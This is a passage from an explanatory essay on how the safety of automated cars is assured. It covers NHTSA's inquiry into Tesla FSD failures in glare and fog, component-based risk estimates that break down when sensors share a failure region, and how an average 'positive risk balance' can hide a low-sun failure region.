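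A camera system with a known failure region, such as glare, isn't necessarily defective if it recognises the glare and hands over to the driver in time. NHTSA is investigating the lack of response to a failure region more than the region itself. It also suspects that drivers didn't know they needed to take over, which weakens the assumption that a supervising driver will correct a drift.

Tesla started developing an update to the detection system on June 28, 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected 3 of the 9 crashes. NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting, and is examining six more incidents. When it closed the first phase, NHTSA noted that Tesla had publicly claimed to have eliminated the effect of glare by processing the camera signal differently, but the agency didn't know which cars had received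 that change.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated July 2, comes closer to asking for a description of a failure region. It asks how far away FSD can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, with measurements such as fog density where available. It also asks which conditions FSD can't recognise, and the time between the first sign of poor visibility, the warning and the handover. A developer with a good failure map could answer most of these questions directly.

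The request defines reduced visibility partly by its effect on FSD, as conditions that stop the system from properly classifying objects or the road ahead. Whether a patch of fog counts as reduced visibility can therefore depend on whether FSD failed in it. The fog density measurements help to avoid this circularity, but only if Tesla has them.

NHTSA also requested total mileage by driving mode, but not by visibility. If FSD had driven 10 million miles in fog, nine crashes would be one-hundredth the rate of nine crashes in 100,000 miles. Without the mileage in each condition, NHTSA can show that failures happen in fog and glare but can't calculate how often.

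Tesla had to answer by August 12. In October 2026, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* listed the case as an engineering analysis, and no recall or closure had become public by November. The same article reports that the Dutch vehicle authority provisionally approved FSD in April 2026 and that an EU-wide vote was expected in December at the earliest. European authorities may decide whether to approve the software before US investigators have established how well the software recognises fog.

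### How much evidence is enough?

A search can't show that no hazards remain, a failure probability estimated by sampling depends on the assumed driving conditions, and a proof covers only its set of inputs. A safety case can combine the three methods, for instance by using a proof for one stretch of road, sampling for the rest and a search near the boundary. But if all three use the same simulator and it renders glare badly, combining them doesn't correct that error.

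Werling and colleagues, speaking for a developer, argue that waiting for statistical evidence from the finished vehicle leads into an "approval trap", since it would take a large fleet many years. They propose to estimate the failures of individual components and calculate the vehicle's risk from those. Their example is a car that brakes when at least two of three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. Allowing for the small sample, they estimate failure probabilities of 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. The probability that at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian is then about

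$$\frac{1\times2+1\times3+2\times3}{1002^2}\approx1.1\times10^{-5}.$$

Testing the complete system to the same level would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure, so the calculation reduces the data needed by a factor of about 100.

This works only if the sensors fail independently, as the example assumes, and they don't if they share a failure region. Suppose that in one encounter in 5,000, heavy spray makes two of the sensors fail together. The true failure probability is then about 19 times the calculated one. The 1,000 encounters have an 82% chance of including no such spray, so the data would probably not reveal the error. BMW's framework covers dependent failures in a separate step, which is therefore one of the most important parts of the safety case. Searching for failure regions that several sensors share could support this step directly.

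An end-to-end driving model adds a difficulty because it has no separate pedestrian detectors whose failures a developer could count and combine. The developer can add an independent emergency-braking system, but the steering model remains a single component. Burton and McDermid explicitly exclude end-to-end applications of machine learning from their proposals because they would raise many more open questions. The most detailed arguments for assuring an automated car therefore don't directly apply to the models that this field now favours.

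Burton and McDermid are also more sceptical than Werling and colleagues about what any argument made before release can establish. They expect some unknown triggering conditions to remain in any complex system, especially combinations that nobody can predict. The argument that such conditions are rare enough is uncertain, and becomes more so as the system grows more complex. They want systems that can cope with unforeseen conditions, and assurance that continues after release. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the international motoring federation FIA similarly calls the new UN rules the beginning of an evolving framework rather than definitive validation.

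Continuing assurance can test claims that are too expensive to test before release. The shuttle's exclusion was supposed to fail no more than once in 50,000 bends, which takes about 150,000 approaches to demonstrate. A fleet of 1,000 shuttles driving 10 hours a day would make that many approaches in 15 days. If the claim holds, the fleet should enter about six excluded bends a month. Thirty entries in a month would show that the claim was false. However, passengers and other road users bear the risk while the fleet collects this evidence. Starting with a small fleet and low speeds reduces the risk, but the evidence then takes longer to collect.

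### The argument from a positive risk balance

Werling and colleagues aim for a positive risk balance, meaning that automated driving causes less harm overall than human driving would. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving made this a condition for approval in 2017. The case for this standard is strong, because human drivers also fail in low sun and demanding near-perfection could block approval of a car that would have prevented deaths.

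But a positive balance can hide a failure region. Take an invented car that has half the risk of a human driver in 99% of its driving and 20 times the risk in the other 1%, which is low sun. Its overall risk relative to a human driver is

$$0.99\times0.5+0.01\times20\approx0.70,$$

so it is about 30% safer. For a commuter who drives towards a low sun 10% of the time, the same calculation gives 2.45, nearly two and a half times the risk of driving themselves. Koopman argues for this reason that a better average isn't enough if the risk shifts to particular groups, such as pedestrians.

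The comparison with human drivers also leaves out a better option. If the developer knows about the region and a human drives in low sun instead, the overall risk falls to about 0.51. The original car was already safer than a human, but that doesn't justify leaving the region in use when the developer could remove most of the remaining excess risk by excluding 1% of the driving. The case for excluding the region is less clear if doing so makes the car so inconvenient that people go back to driving themselves. If humans did 40% of the driving, the overall risk would be 0.70, the same as with no exclusion.
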